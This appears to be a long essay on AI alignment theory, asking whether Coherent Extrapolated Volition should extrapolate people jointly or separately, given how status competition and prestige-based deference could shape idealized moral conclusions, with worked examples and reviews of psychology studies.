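The argument against extrapolating people together combines four claims:

1. People would still want status after idealization.
2. Interaction would give them an audience and something to compete for.
3. The resulting differences in rank would change what people conclude.
4. No later step in the procedure would repair the damage.

If all four claims are true, the output depends partly on who gained standing or what the group happened to reward, and people might not have endorsed it if these had been different.

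Researchers can study in ordinary people whether interaction leads to competition and whether rank changes conclusions. They can observe whether strangers form rank orders and whether a speaker's standing affects listeners' moral views. Applying the results to idealized people requires a further argument.

Whether the motive would survive is also partly an empirical question. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that human brains reliably learn what counts as high status and that many people care a great deal about it. A motive this deeply rooted probably wouldn't disappear just because someone knew more and thought faster. As a small illustration, when Wei Dai asked a commenter on his essay what they would want in a personal utopia, their low-confidence answer included high status for themselves, insofar as not everybody could have it.

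People can also want status for reasons other than vanity. As *Social status part 2/2* explains, people who mostly lead satisfy more of their other desires, because they decide what to eat and what to talk about. A selfless person who wanted to end animal suffering would want status for the same reason, even if she didn't care about being admired, because people are more likely to protect animals if they listen to her. In an extrapolation that will settle the future of humanity, anyone with strong moral views would have an excellent reason to want influence.

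A designer could define an idealized person as someone who doesn't care about status, but that would be making a moral decision on everyone's behalf. Ngo thinks that fear drives much status-seeking, and that people can and should become less status-oriented. Wei Dai doubts that this is possible or a good idea, because concern for status seems to support much of human morality and society. If Storr is right that status rewards people for helping others, removing the desire for it could also make people help less.

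The claim that no later step repairs the damage is mostly about how the procedure works. A vote at the end comes too late, and extrapolated people can replace the initial dynamic only if they see something wrong with it. Wei Dai has suggested why they might see the problem and still not mention it. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, hopes for a society that structures collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time. In a January 2026 comment, Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also said that morality is in large part a status game, but that talking about status generally lowers one's own, since nobody wants to admit to holding a moral view to gain status. He thinks people therefore tend to ignore the subject, and that this may be unfixable whatever technical or philosophical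 advances they make.

This argument is more convincing about confessions than about status in general, which Storr wrote a book about and some psychologists study for a living. It is much harder to say that you hold your view of animals because your friends admire it, or that everyone is agreeing with Chloe because of who she is. Unfortunately, those remarks would be the most useful ones in a deliberation that had gone wrong.

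How much people lose by saying such things also depends on who can hear them. In a long reflection, people would have to say them in front of one another. A CEV could in principle use what each modelled person privately suspected, which would help if they suspected something. Wei Dai once wondered whether people could make it high-status to reason explicitly about status, so he has not always thought the problem hopeless.

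The argument can also work without the claim about motives, since the dead moral teacher sways her readers without seeking status. But it would lose the filial piety example, in which the value becomes more extreme because people who want to be admired try to outdo one another. Curing everyone of vanity might therefore stop the escalation, even if people still deferred to others.

### When deference looks like agreement

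In the galaxies example, deference moved a group's answer up or down a scale. It can also unite a divided group on either side of a question. As an illustration, suppose that Dina, Emil and Farah are discussing a proposal to let people edit their own memories. On a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support), with 0.5 as the neutral point, Dina starts at 0.9 and the other two at 0.3. They revise their views by the same rule as Ana, Ben and Chloe:

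equal weights: (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5

Dina favoured: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66

Emil favoured: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42

With equal weights, the group ends up neutral. The whole group supports the proposal if everyone gives Dina a weight of 0.6 and opposes it if everyone gives that weight to Emil, though again nobody has offered a new reason.

Before the discussion, CEV would have found no coherence, since Dina strongly supported the proposal and two people opposed it. Afterwards, three people support it at 0.66. That support may be too weak for Yudkowsky's AI to act on, but nobody opposes the proposal any more. Agreement reached through deference counts towards coherence as much as if Dina had persuaded the others with evidence about memory.

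Whether the AI can detect the problem from the spread in results depends on how often the favoured person changes between runs. If it runs the extrapolation a hundred times, and Dina is favoured in fifty runs and Emil in the other fifty, it gets both answers and should leave the decision open.

If Dina is so eloquent that she is favoured in 98 runs, the AI sees hardly any spread, as it did when Chloe was predictably charming. The safeguard is therefore weakest against people with the largest advantages in charm, confidence or existing fame, because they are the most likely to win every time. Under CEV, the AI would be more confident in the result of a one-sided contest for status than in the result of a close one.

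A designer could test for this by giving each person the extra weight in turn, including people who would never have gained it on their own. The answers would vary between 0.66 and 0.42, so the designer would know that the conclusion depended on rank. They still wouldn't know whether the conclusion was wrong, because the test would give the same numbers if Dina had earned her standing by studying what happens to people who edit their memories.

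The test would also miss the kind of competition that Wei Dai describes in China. When everyone competes to be the most filial child, any winner gains standing by pushing the same value further, so a designer could swap the winners in every run and still get an extreme version of filial piety. The answers would differ if people competed over honesty or courage in some runs, but an extrapolation begins with people who already admire particular things, so the same competition could easily start in every run.

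## The case for extrapolating each person separately, and its cost

Extrapolating people one at a time removes the audience for a moral display, the rank it could win, and the people who would defer to the winner. Someone extrapolated alone may still be vain, but has nobody to compete with. Villagers can't try to be more filial than their neighbours, for example, and Chloe can't use her charm to influence people who never meet her.

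Extrapolating each person separately is simpler than limiting the influence of rank within a shared discussion. The designer doesn't have to list improper influences or decide whether wanting status is a vice. Ana doesn't have to judge whether she admires Chloe for good reasons after she has already come to admire her.

Extrapolating people separately also makes their agreement stronger evidence that they are right, just as questioning witnesses separately does. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of finding it. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the other one, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time. In the example about editing memories, Dina, Emil and Farah, extrapolated separately, would keep disagreeing unless facts or further thought changed their minds, and the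 AI would leave the matter open, which seems right.

### Who has proposed it

Philosophers have extrapolated people one at a time since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, compare CEV with later theories of this kind, in which a person's good is what an ideal version of that person would advise. Because these theories concern one person's good, they don't need a method for combining the advice of eight billion people's ideal versions.

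Nick Tarleton makes the most direct proposal for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010), calling it "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". The procedure first corrects each person's factual mistakes and lets each of them reflect. After this is finished, the extrapolated people negotiate a single utility function (a scoring of outcomes) for the AI to pursue. Yudkowsky's one-way argument doesn't count against this procedure, because the final decision is still collective. Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement between "extrapolated individual volitions", so both procedures need a result for each person, but only his has people interact while they are being extrapolated.

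The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also avoids a shared development, but by not extrapolating anyone. His *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) proposes collecting each person's present goals and beliefs, called a "gobs" (goal and belief set), and searching for one gobs that does well on logical consistency, compactness, support from evidence, and average similarity to the ones people hold. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that told him what he really wanted. In his version of the story of Fred and Steve, Fred wants to marry Susie, but the AI discovers that she reminds Fred of his mother and that an improved Fred would be disgusted, so it leaves the marriage out of his volition.

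Goertzel also doubts that anyone could predict how people would respond to losing their false beliefs, partly because each person's reaction depends on the reactions of others nearby. Individual extrapolation leaves those other people out. If Fred would take the loss of his religion well among friends but badly alone, the procedure will predict that he takes it badly, even though he would probably have friends around him.

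Aggregating people's present views prevents new contests for status but accepts the results of past ones. If a singer persuades a million fans that zoos are wicked, an average over the population counts the singer's opinion a million times. Goertzel considers using only the views people hold in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude rage and mania, but fans can hold the singer's opinion calmly. Ed Porter, commenting on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever get to aggregate the views of a public free from manipulation by powerful interest groups. Goertzel later worried that readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, in 2012 he proposed a "conceptual blend" of different perspectives instead, which makes it harder to say how much any one person's influence counts.

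### Splitting up and meeting again

Real people could also separate, as Christiano suggests his rivals Alice and Bob might, and they would reconvene when ready. He thinks they could perhaps stay in some kind of contact while apart, but not learn from each other.

Alice and Bob may find it harder to reunite than to separate. If Bob has become hostile while they were apart, he has good reason to sound friendly. Christiano thinks that good-faith negotiation might then be very difficult until both sides have reached technological maturity, when there is little left to invent. He mentions two remedies that he calls exotic. Alice and Bob could show each other details of what happened while they were apart. Or each could join a new community built for the purpose, with origins that the other trusts, though this would give Bob people to impress as well as company.

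People who separate also lose a check on their mistakes. Christiano imagines that Bob's community has dysfunctional habits of reasoning and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. A third person, Charlie, is so careless that he would drive himself mad if he deliberated for long enough. At present, both would gradually lose influence to people who were more accurate or more careful. If everyone's share of the future is safe whatever they conclude, Christiano says, others may only be able to wait for them to recover.

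CEV would avoid some of these problems. Modelled people can't build weapons while they are apart, and an AI that can read their minds doesn't have to trust Bob when he says he is friendly. The AI would still have to decide what to do about Charlie. A friend might have noticed after a year that he was becoming strange, but an AI that stops him has to judge which of his new ideas are madness.

### Status inside a solitary thinker

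Isolation can preserve the influence of whoever people admired when the extrapolation began. Suppose that Ana and Ben spent their twenties listening to Chloe, and both now believe that humanity should leave 54% of the galaxies alone. The AI isolates them from each other, finds that they still agree, and treats this as two independent judgments, even though both came from Chloe.

Self-knowledge would undo some of this. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes Betty, who feels passionate about a cause but would reject that passion if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Betty can learn this even if she is extrapolated alone, because the AI can tell her. But someone else might learn the same thing about a value and keep it. A doctor who first chose medicine to impress his father may now love it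 for other reasons, and he would be foolish to give it up because of how it started.

One test Carlsmith discusses for telling persuasion from brainwashing is whether the process would have worked whatever its content. If Chloe could have talked Ana into any percentage, Ana should distrust the 54 percent. But the test also counts against many attachments that people want to keep. Someone who loves their home town would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. A strict version of the test would therefore remove much of what makes Ana who she is, as well as Chloe's influence.

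A person who thinks alone can also keep wanting rank. If she knows that the AI will later compare her conclusions with everyone else's, she still has an audience. The designer could hide the comparison from her, but CEV is supposed to give people more knowledge. Even someone who expected no readers could imagine some. A historian working alone may still write for rivals whose contempt she fears, and Storr thinks people who do good in private enjoy imagined approval. Imagined rivals are less dangerous than real ones in one respect, because they don't respond by trying harder. The son in the filial village might cook an elaborate dinner to impress imagined neighbours, but that wouldn't push anyone else to cook a better one.

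The procedure itself could take over Chloe's role. Carlsmith points out that a good deal in everyday life depends on whom you happen to meet. You might meet Suzy, a young doctor who likes the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and soon be living with her in Delaware, with a copy of Seneca and libertarian friends. Extrapolating you alone removes Suzy, but the procedure still has to present books and experiences in some order, and Carlsmith suspects that the order could change where a person ends up even if they eventually read everything. If every isolated person encounters the same philosopher first, that philosopher could have more influence than any celebrity. The AI could vary the order between runs and check how much the results differ, which is much easier to do with a reading list than with a society.

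### Combining the results

People meet again in Tarleton's negotiation, but only after they have finished reflecting. A charming speaker therefore has less chance to change what Ana wants, though the speaker could still influence what Ana gets from the negotiation.

Bargains depend on what each side can expect if the talks fail. Suppose that Ana and Ben are dividing 100 galaxies. Without a deal, Ana would keep 40, Ben would get nothing, and the remaining 60 would go to waste. If they split the gain from agreeing equally, the result is:

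Ana: 40 + 60/2 = 70

Ben: 0 + 60/2 = 30

They split the gain fairly, but Ana ends up with more than twice as much because she started higher. If her 40 reflects wealth or military power from before the extrapolation, dominance still shapes the result, even though no one made a threat.

If an AI calculated a settlement instead of staging a negotiation, nobody would have an audience, but somebody would still have to choose the calculation. Without contact, Ana, Ben and Chloe would leave 0%, 0% and 90% of the galaxies alone. The average is 30% and the median is 0%, and they couldn't settle which the AI should use by reflecting alone. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must decide in advance whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the procedure, because its initial design determines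 how it will consider them. He compares this to voting rights in the United States and elsewhere, where men first voted on whether women could vote.

Social extrapolation also needs a rule for combining people's views, at least until everyone agrees. But people who have talked to each other may have fewer disagreements for the rule to settle. Individual extrapolation leaves more for the rule to decide, which gives more influence to whoever chose it.

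### What "knew more" can replace

The case for extrapolating people separately is strongest if the AI can give them everything they would have learned from one another. It can probably give them the facts. It could have told the city official about the religious minority's burial rule even if he never met any of the group's members. It could also supply arguments that nobody has thought of yet, including objections his opponents would have raised, without saying who would have raised them.

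Yudkowsky has wondered whether Archimedes, thinking alone in a spacesuit, would eventually have reached modern morality, but he leaves the question open. Archimedes would have a much better chance with a library, but reading an objection is different from having someone press it. People are good at finding reasons why a criticism applies to somebody else, and a book can't respond when they do. A sufficiently capable AI could, but it would then be acting as a conversation partner, and the person might well start trying to please it.

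Knowledge may also not be enough when people need to learn to care about someone. Sometimes they only need to imagine more vividly. Carlsmith describes Denny, who is inclined to buy a grand piano rather than give $10,000 to a malaria charity. Denny would donate if he vividly imagined what it means to save those lives, and he wouldn't have to meet anyone to do that. Yudkowsky considers a father whose custom is to have his daughter's genitals cut. He would require the father at least to know the alternative lives she could lead as though he had lived them himself, but says this might or might not give the father full empathy.

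The philosopher David Sobel has raised a related difficulty for ideal advisers. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 report, he holds that some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible remedy he sees is for the person to live the lives in turn, with amnesia after each, and then recover all the memories at once. He doubts that this would work, since a person who remembers everything may no longer appreciate what each life was like to live, and the process might drive them insane. If Ana has to live through thirty years of friendship with Ben to judge that life, she needs Ben or a very good model of him, and the model would also have opinions about her.

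Norms that people make together are even harder to replace. Two neighbours might agree not to play the drums after nine. An AI could predict this agreement from their separate preferences, and nine might be the perfect time. But if the AI only predicted the agreement, the neighbours wouldn't have promised each other anything, so neither would wrong the other by drumming at ten. If people partly value having settled the terms of their shared life with one another, separate extrapolation can discover this but can't settle those terms on their behalf.

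### Two experiments on talking

Psychologists have measured how much discussion helps when a question has a right answer. In the usual version of the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back, and the solver must turn over only the cards that could show that the rule is false. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4.

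In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a selection task to 143 college students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. Moshman and Geil attribute the difference to students reasoning together rather than to imitation or peer pressure.

The simplest alternative is that a group succeeds whenever it contains one person who would have solved the task alone. At a 9% success rate, the chance of at least one solver is:

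group of five: 1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%

group of six: 1 − 0.91⁶ = 43%

The groups did much better than this, which suggests that students found answers together that none of them would have found alone. But the 9% rate for individuals is based on only three people out of 32. If the true rate were 20%, the same calculation would give 67% and 74%, and most of the gap would disappear.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) studied estimates instead of logic. They asked a live crowd of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally gave revised individual estimates. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the initial individual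 ones. The average of four group answers, from twenty people, was more accurate than the average from thousands of people answering alone.

This result counts against the simplest version of the argument from witnesses, in which any conversation spoils the evidence. However, the groups in Navajas and colleagues' experiment did not talk to one another. A confident man who thought the tower was a kilometre high could mislead the four other people in his group, but the other groups' answers would dilute his mistake. In a single conversation among thousands, he might have misled far more people. The experiment therefore supports talking in small, separate groups, and gives much less support to one shared development for all humanity.

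Neither result settles what idealized people would lose by thinking alone. Someone who thought faster and more carefully would solve the card task without help, and someone who knew more would already know the height of the tower. On questions like these, idealization and discussion provide the same benefit, so an idealized person might not need discussion.

Answers to questions about values are also harder to check than answers to the card puzzle. A student who sees why the 7 matters can show the others, and they can check the reasoning whatever they think of the student. People have no comparable way to check whether humanity should leave 30% of the galaxies alone. Some moral disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or logic, and discussion should help with those. Where no such mistake exists, people may rely more on a speaker's confidence or reputation, and researchers can't score the group's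 answer against a correct one. Someone who believes reasoning can find moral truths will expect the two experiments to carry over to values better than Carlsmith would, since on the view he examines, a person's idealized attitudes are what make something valuable for that person.

### Ghost civilizations and private societies

Some designs try to give each person the benefits of company without involving other people. Carlsmith imagines "ghost civilizations", hypothetical societies of idealized selves that can explore and argue at length while the actual person decides how much authority to give their conclusions. He also cites Muehlhauser's suggestion that many copies of a person could argue with one another and with others, and reach a conclusion through markets, votes, trades and bets. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe a smaller design, a parliament of versions of one person that start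 from different times in that person's life and develop along different paths.

A society of copies has some protection against prestige, because the copies all begin with the same talents and a copy of Chloe knows how Chloe's charm works. But they will diverge over time. If one copy spends a century studying ecology, the rest will have good reason to defer to her about ecology, but they may also defer to her on subjects she knows no better than they do. Markets would also make some copies richer than others. Carlsmith complains that people who propose such schemes rarely say which norms and institutions would govern the copies, and he doubts that anyone can identify the best ones without first making value judgments.

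He also considers adding supervisors. Ten copies might think for a thousand years, taking a step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He sees no reason to stop at ten copies or one level of checking. But supervisors have higher status by definition, so a copy who wants influence has an obvious reason to seek the role.

Copies of Ana would also share her blind spots, and even a million of them might never think of what Ben would have said. So a designer could give Ana a private society containing models of everyone else, and do the same for Ben and Chloe. Each society would be a complete social extrapolation with its own speakers, followers and fashions, so this approach would multiply rank orders instead of removing them. It may still be useful, because it matters whether the same people win in each society.

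In the earlier example, the person with prestige had a weight of 0.6 and the others had 0.2 each. Suppose that each private society favours the person it was built for:

Ana's society: 18

Ben's society: 18

Chloe's society: 54

average: (18 + 18 + 54) / 3 = 30

The average is what equal weights would have given, so the advantages cancel out. The AI would also see that the societies disagree, whereas a single society in which Chloe had prestige would have reported a unanimous 54. But if Chloe is charming enough to win in all three, every society reports 54 and the average is 54. Private societies therefore correct for standing that people gain by luck or by being at the centre of attention, but not for an advantage that works everywhere.

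They would also be enormous, since eight billion societies of eight billion people would contain 64 billion billion modelled people. Muehlhauser and crazy88 already worry that accurate simulations of one person's possible selves might create beings to whom we owe something. If the models were conscious, the procedure would create a vast population with lives and grievances of its own to find out what a much smaller one wants. If they were too crude to be conscious, Ana might not learn from the model of Ben what she would have learned from the real Ben.

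## The case for keeping prestige as a guide to learning

People who think alone have no teachers, and people often find good teachers by noticing whom others listen to. A defender of social extrapolation could therefore accept that status differences would return but deny that this is a defect. If Chloe knows more about galaxies, a procedure that forced Ana and Ben to give everyone's opinion equal weight would leave them worse informed.

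### Paying for lessons with deference

*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the evidence on Henrich and Gil-White's theory from *The evolution of prestige* and uses the example of hunting to explain the problem that deference solves.

Suppose a young man wants to learn from the best hunter in his camp. Big animals are scarce, so a skilled hunter can have a bad month and a poor one can get lucky. It could take him years to work out who is best by counting kills. But the older hunters have watched each other for decades, and he can see whom they copy and respect, so he starts by learning from that person.

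The beginner then has to get close enough to learn, but an expert has little reason to put up with him. So he offers deference in return, for instance by praising the hunter and helping him unasked. Other people can see this deference, so the next beginner knows whom to approach. Jiménez and Mesoudi notice a weakness here, because an expert already surrounded by admirers will have little time for one more, however hard the newcomer tries to please.

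The beginner also can't tell which of the hunter's habits bring success. His success might come from his bow, his tracking or even how well he sleeps, so copying nearly everything is the safe choice, even if it means wearing a useless charm. This is why Henrich and Gil-White expect prestigious people to have influence outside their own field.

Deference from many people is a better sign of skill than confidence because it is hard to fake. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that groups tend to give confident people higher rank, but confident people may overestimate themselves. A newcomer deciding whether to learn from Chloe should therefore care less about how sure she sounds than about whether knowledgeable people listen to her. This helps only if they aren't listening because she sounds sure.

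### Whether people follow the right people

Prestige is a good guide to learning only if admired people know more. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a better reputation as hunters had better aim, could pull a bow harder and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon fit this pattern less well. Men whom villagers named as important for their personal qualities knew no more than others about medicinal plants. Good hunters received respect but had no extra influence over disputes at village meetings, where formal education and fluent Spanish mattered instead.

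Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people may keep respecting skills that no longer matter. They find it hard to say whether prestige generally correlates with skill, partly because some studies asked only whom villagers *believed* to be knowledgeable.

The evidence that people copy prestigious people is also mixed. In one experiment in the review, adults designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons and could see how long other players had looked at each design. They tended to copy the designs that had attracted the most attention. In the last season they could also see everyone's scores. This should have made attention irrelevant, since it was unrelated to success in the game, but players used scores and attention about equally.

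In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (2020), Brand, Heap and colleagues found, more reassuringly, that participants relied on prestige only when it had some connection with success and they couldn't see scores directly. But the experiment in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026), by Morgan, Watson and colleagues, looks more like the arrowhead game. According to ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), 800 volunteers judged which colour appeared most often among some dots and then had to copy somebody. They could see how accurate each person had been and how often others had copied that person. Both affected whom they copied, and popularity sometimes mattered more. The researchers' simulations suggest that natural selection would favour this tendency anyway, so a habit that sometimes misleads people can still be better than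 no guide.

People seem to copy an admired person outside that person's field less than Henrich and Gil-White expected. Jiménez and Mesoudi found only one experiment on this, by Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012). Children aged three and four saw bystanders pay attention to one adult and ignore another, and later shared the preferences of the adult who had received attention. But if she had earned the attention by choosing foods, they didn't follow her choice of objects. The influence of celebrities suggests that prestige sometimes carries over to other fields, though Jiménez and Mesoudi call this evidence anecdotal.

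In a later study, *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) had 397 people take a quiz about art, geography, languages and weights. In the second round, players who wanted to copy someone could look up how often others had copied each player before. They strongly preferred figures from the same topic as the question. When they could choose only between figures from a different topic and a random player number, they chose the figures.

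The players seem to have treated prestige from other topics as weak evidence. This was roughly right, because people who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on the rest. The correlation between first-round and second-round scores was 0.47 to 0.71 within a topic and 0.29 to 0.55 across topics.

Idealized people should be at least as sensible, and would know that an astronomer's fame doesn't make her an expert on medicine. Whether her fame should count at all when she argues that humanity ought to leave most galaxies alone is harder to say. She may reason well in general, and Brand and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability could help people succeed in fields as different as science and ethics. These researchers could measure how far skill at geography carries over to art, but nobody has a comparable measure for astronomy and moral judgment.

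### What could correct a moral reputation

Players in the quiz gained prestige by answering correctly. During the first round, they could see one another's scores, and those who copied chose the highest scorer about 96% of the time. The players with the most followers were therefore usually good at the topic. A hunter can also lose his reputation if he keeps coming home with nothing. It is less obvious how people would discover that an admired moral teacher was wrong.

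In a simple model, two teachers, one better than the other, begin with one pupil each. A thousand newcomers arrive one at a time, and each joins a teacher with a probability equal to that teacher's share of the pupils so far. The better teacher's final share is equally likely to be almost anything between 0 and 100%. In about 40% of cases, one teacher ends up with more than 80% of the pupils, and that teacher is as likely to be the worse one as the better one.

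Now suppose that each newcomer has a probability *c* of being able to tell who is better and joining that teacher, and otherwise follows the crowd as before. The better teacher's average share is:

*c* = 0: 50%

*c* = 0.1: 73%

*c* = 0.5: 98%

If even one newcomer in ten can check what the teachers say, the better teacher's share of students keeps growing as more people arrive, and those who follow the crowd benefit too. If nobody can check, one teacher may still become famous, but her fame is not evidence that she is right.

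People can partly check moral views by looking at the lives of those who follow them. If a teacher recommends arranged marriages, her followers can eventually report whether they are happy. But someone has to decide how much happiness matters, and followers who have learned to admire endurance may regard an unhappy marriage as a success. People can also look for contradictions in a teacher's views, but this would not discredit a fanatic whose views are consistent.

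A designer could compare the teacher's views with what people conclude when their values are extrapolated separately. If almost nobody reaches her view without meeting her, that is a reason to distrust her influence. But she may also have noticed something everyone else missed, in which case they need to learn from her.

The closest evidence comes from taste, where no right answer can reveal a mistake. In one study that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, researchers showed portraits to laypeople and art experts and told some of them that the pictures came from a famous New York museum. This made the experts like the pictures more but made little difference to the laypeople. The experts also preferred moderately attractive faces to highly attractive ones. The researchers suggest that art and expert taste may have changed together in a runaway process, each pushing the other further from what most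 people enjoy.

In another study, people liked quotations just as much when they were attributed to an invented, unknown person as when they were attributed to someone famous. Jiménez and Mesoudi suspect that the task was too easy and unimportant for people to need guidance, and that prestige matters more when a question is hard and people care about the answer. People deciding what to do with the galaxies would be more like the art experts. The study of those experts can't show whether they had lost touch with beauty or learned to see more of it, and people judging an idealized morality from outside would face the same uncertainty.

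A defender of prestige can also reply that people don't admire others only for being right. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that generous people tend to gain prestige and that generosity is difficult to fake. If people copied the values of those who were generous to them, prestige could be one of the forces contributing to niceness that Yudkowsky hopes to include.

### Honour and foot-binding

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that concern for standing has helped produce moral progress. His examples are the end of the Atlantic slave trade, foot-binding in China and duelling among the British aristocracy. Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion* quotes him calling honour "part of the social mechanism" for getting people to do the right thing. He admits that honour has an undemocratic and hierarchical side and wants to make it more democratic.

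For centuries, elite Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, a practice New Humanist describes as essential to the honour of the mandarin, or imperial official. According to The Independent's *The Honour Code*, China had once felt no need of other countries' respect or ideas, but came to need both as its power declined. The ruling elite began to see foot-binding as shameful and abandoned it. Reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that stopped on its own might have ruined its daughter's chances of marriage, but one that joined a society knew that other members' sons could marry her.

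If this account is right, people still wanted standing, but the behaviour that earned it was reversed. *Review of THE HONOR CODE* notes that honour had sustained all three practices for centuries before it ended them within a few decades.

A writer in The Independent thinks that changes in international and class power really caused the revolutions Appiah describes. A reviewer in the Times Literary Supplement (2011) objects that Appiah doesn't compare honour with gain, which can also give people a reason to do right. Both objections have some force in the Chinese case. China was weakened and had practical reasons to please stronger countries, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from shame.

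Even if honour caused the changes in Appiah's cases, it would have worked just as well against a good custom that powerful foreigners despised. The cases show that status can spread a moral improvement through a society, but status doesn't explain why the change was an improvement.

His argument is also stronger for a long reflection than for CEV. People often know a practice is wrong but continue it because their neighbours expect it, so making the practice dishonourable can get them to stop. CEV acts on what people would want, so a father who already wished he could leave his daughter's feet unbound would count against foot-binding even if honour played no part. Honour would improve an extrapolation only if it changed what people valued, for example by making fathers reconsider a custom they had never questioned.

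### Competition as a check on bad reasoning

Competition between groups could also correct misplaced prestige. A community that admires foolish teachers may become poorer or weaker than its neighbours, and its teachers may then lose their audience. Christiano recognizes this benefit and calls losing it "scary", but on balance he still favours shielding deliberation from competition.

Wei Dai asks whether deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. He thinks our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up with richer countries. He suspects that few people would know how to deliberate well without that pressure.

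Christiano sees the difference between optimists and pessimists as one of degree. Optimists think a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, while pessimists think nearly everyone goes wrong and progress would be impossible without competition. An extreme pessimist would have to keep splitting humanity into groups and letting the successful ones replace the rest.

Christiano's and Wei Dai's estimates of how much value bad deliberation will lose reflect this difference. Christiano expects humanity to lose 10% of the future's potential value to avoidable errors. He thinks competition might halve that loss, but wouldn't prevent most of the harder errors. So on his figures, competition is worth roughly 5% of the future's potential value, or a little more. Wei Dai expects a much larger loss. He doesn't say how much of it competition would prevent, but it could be a large part if deliberation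 depends on competition as heavily as he fears.

As evidence of decline, Wei Dai says that people in local policy debates had started to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and that several people close to him couldn't be talked out of believing that a US election was stolen. These examples show that standards can get worse, but not that the damage lasts. Wei Dai concedes that he has no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future, but he asks why Christiano is so confident that nearly everyone would eventually recover. Christiano worries more that people will make a bad view permanent before they have had time to recover from it, so he would consider temporary restrictions on some binding commitments.

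Competition has the same weakness as honour, because the groups that win don't necessarily have better values. A country that reasons carelessly about chemistry will be worse at making explosives and will suffer against its rivals, but a country that is cruel to animals may suffer no disadvantage. Competition is therefore a better check on factual beliefs than on moral ones, and idealized people would need less help with facts.

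Christiano suggests keeping safer contests, such as states competing to be great places to live. A CEV could do something similar by letting modelled people move between communities. People would then leave communities where moral fashions had made life miserable, provided they still minded being miserable.

### A community that admires careful inquiry

Wei Dai gives LessWrong as an example of a status game that rewards good reasoning. His early posts there often pointed out where Yudkowsky, its founder, hadn't been careful enough. He says the biggest rewards go to people who back up new ideas with careful arguments. This suggests that a designer needn't remove status if people can be led to admire the right behaviour.

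However, a community can value something without rewarding it. One commenter told Wei Dai that people on LessWrong gain status mainly from writing posts, and that it is hard to write a post whose main purpose is to point out a lack of care. The commenter expected to gain almost nothing from their own dissenting comment.

People also play more than one status game at once. Wei Dai says that Yudkowsky and his institute spent years pursuing a plan to build the first artificial general intelligence and make it safe, which Wei Dai warned would probably backfire. Wei Dai thinks Yudkowsky was also playing a game that rewards heroism and saving the world. The community's respect for criticism may have encouraged the warning, but it didn't stop the plan.

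Ngo doubts that careful reasoning should be promoted so widely. He points out that intellectuals have often been the most fervent believers in ideologies such as communism, while ordinary people took them less seriously. He also credits his own best ideas to a willingness to be less careful, because he shares half-formed thoughts and improves them later. Wei Dai replies that he means reasoning much more careful than what usually passes for philosophy, and that sharing half-formed ideas is fine if nobody becomes too confident in them. Ngo then asks who reasons this carefully, since they agree that most academic philosophers don't and that even Yudkowsky fell short.

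If a community's most respected members decide who counts as careful, they can reward people who agree with them while sincerely believing that they are rewarding care. It is safer to admire things that outsiders can check, such as finding a contradiction or admitting a mistake.

Even this would correct people's reasoning more reliably than their values. The villagers who compete to be the most filial could start to admire whoever found the most errors in arguments about filial piety. They would probably give up some of their worst arguments, but a son who believed he owed his parents everything could still make the broth without contradicting himself.

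## Do rank orders form among people who start as equals?

A designer of CEV could remove everyone's fame, wealth and office before the modelled people met, but that would protect the result only if new rank orders didn't form. Nobody has extrapolated a population to test this, but researchers have observed strangers of similar background working together and measured how much ordinary people care about status.

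### Wanting respect and wanting more of it

Some psychologists, including Mark Leary, think people seek status mainly because they want others to like and accept them. If so, people who felt fully accepted might have little reason to compete. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, argue instead that people want status for its own sake. They define status as prestige, as distinct from power or wealth.

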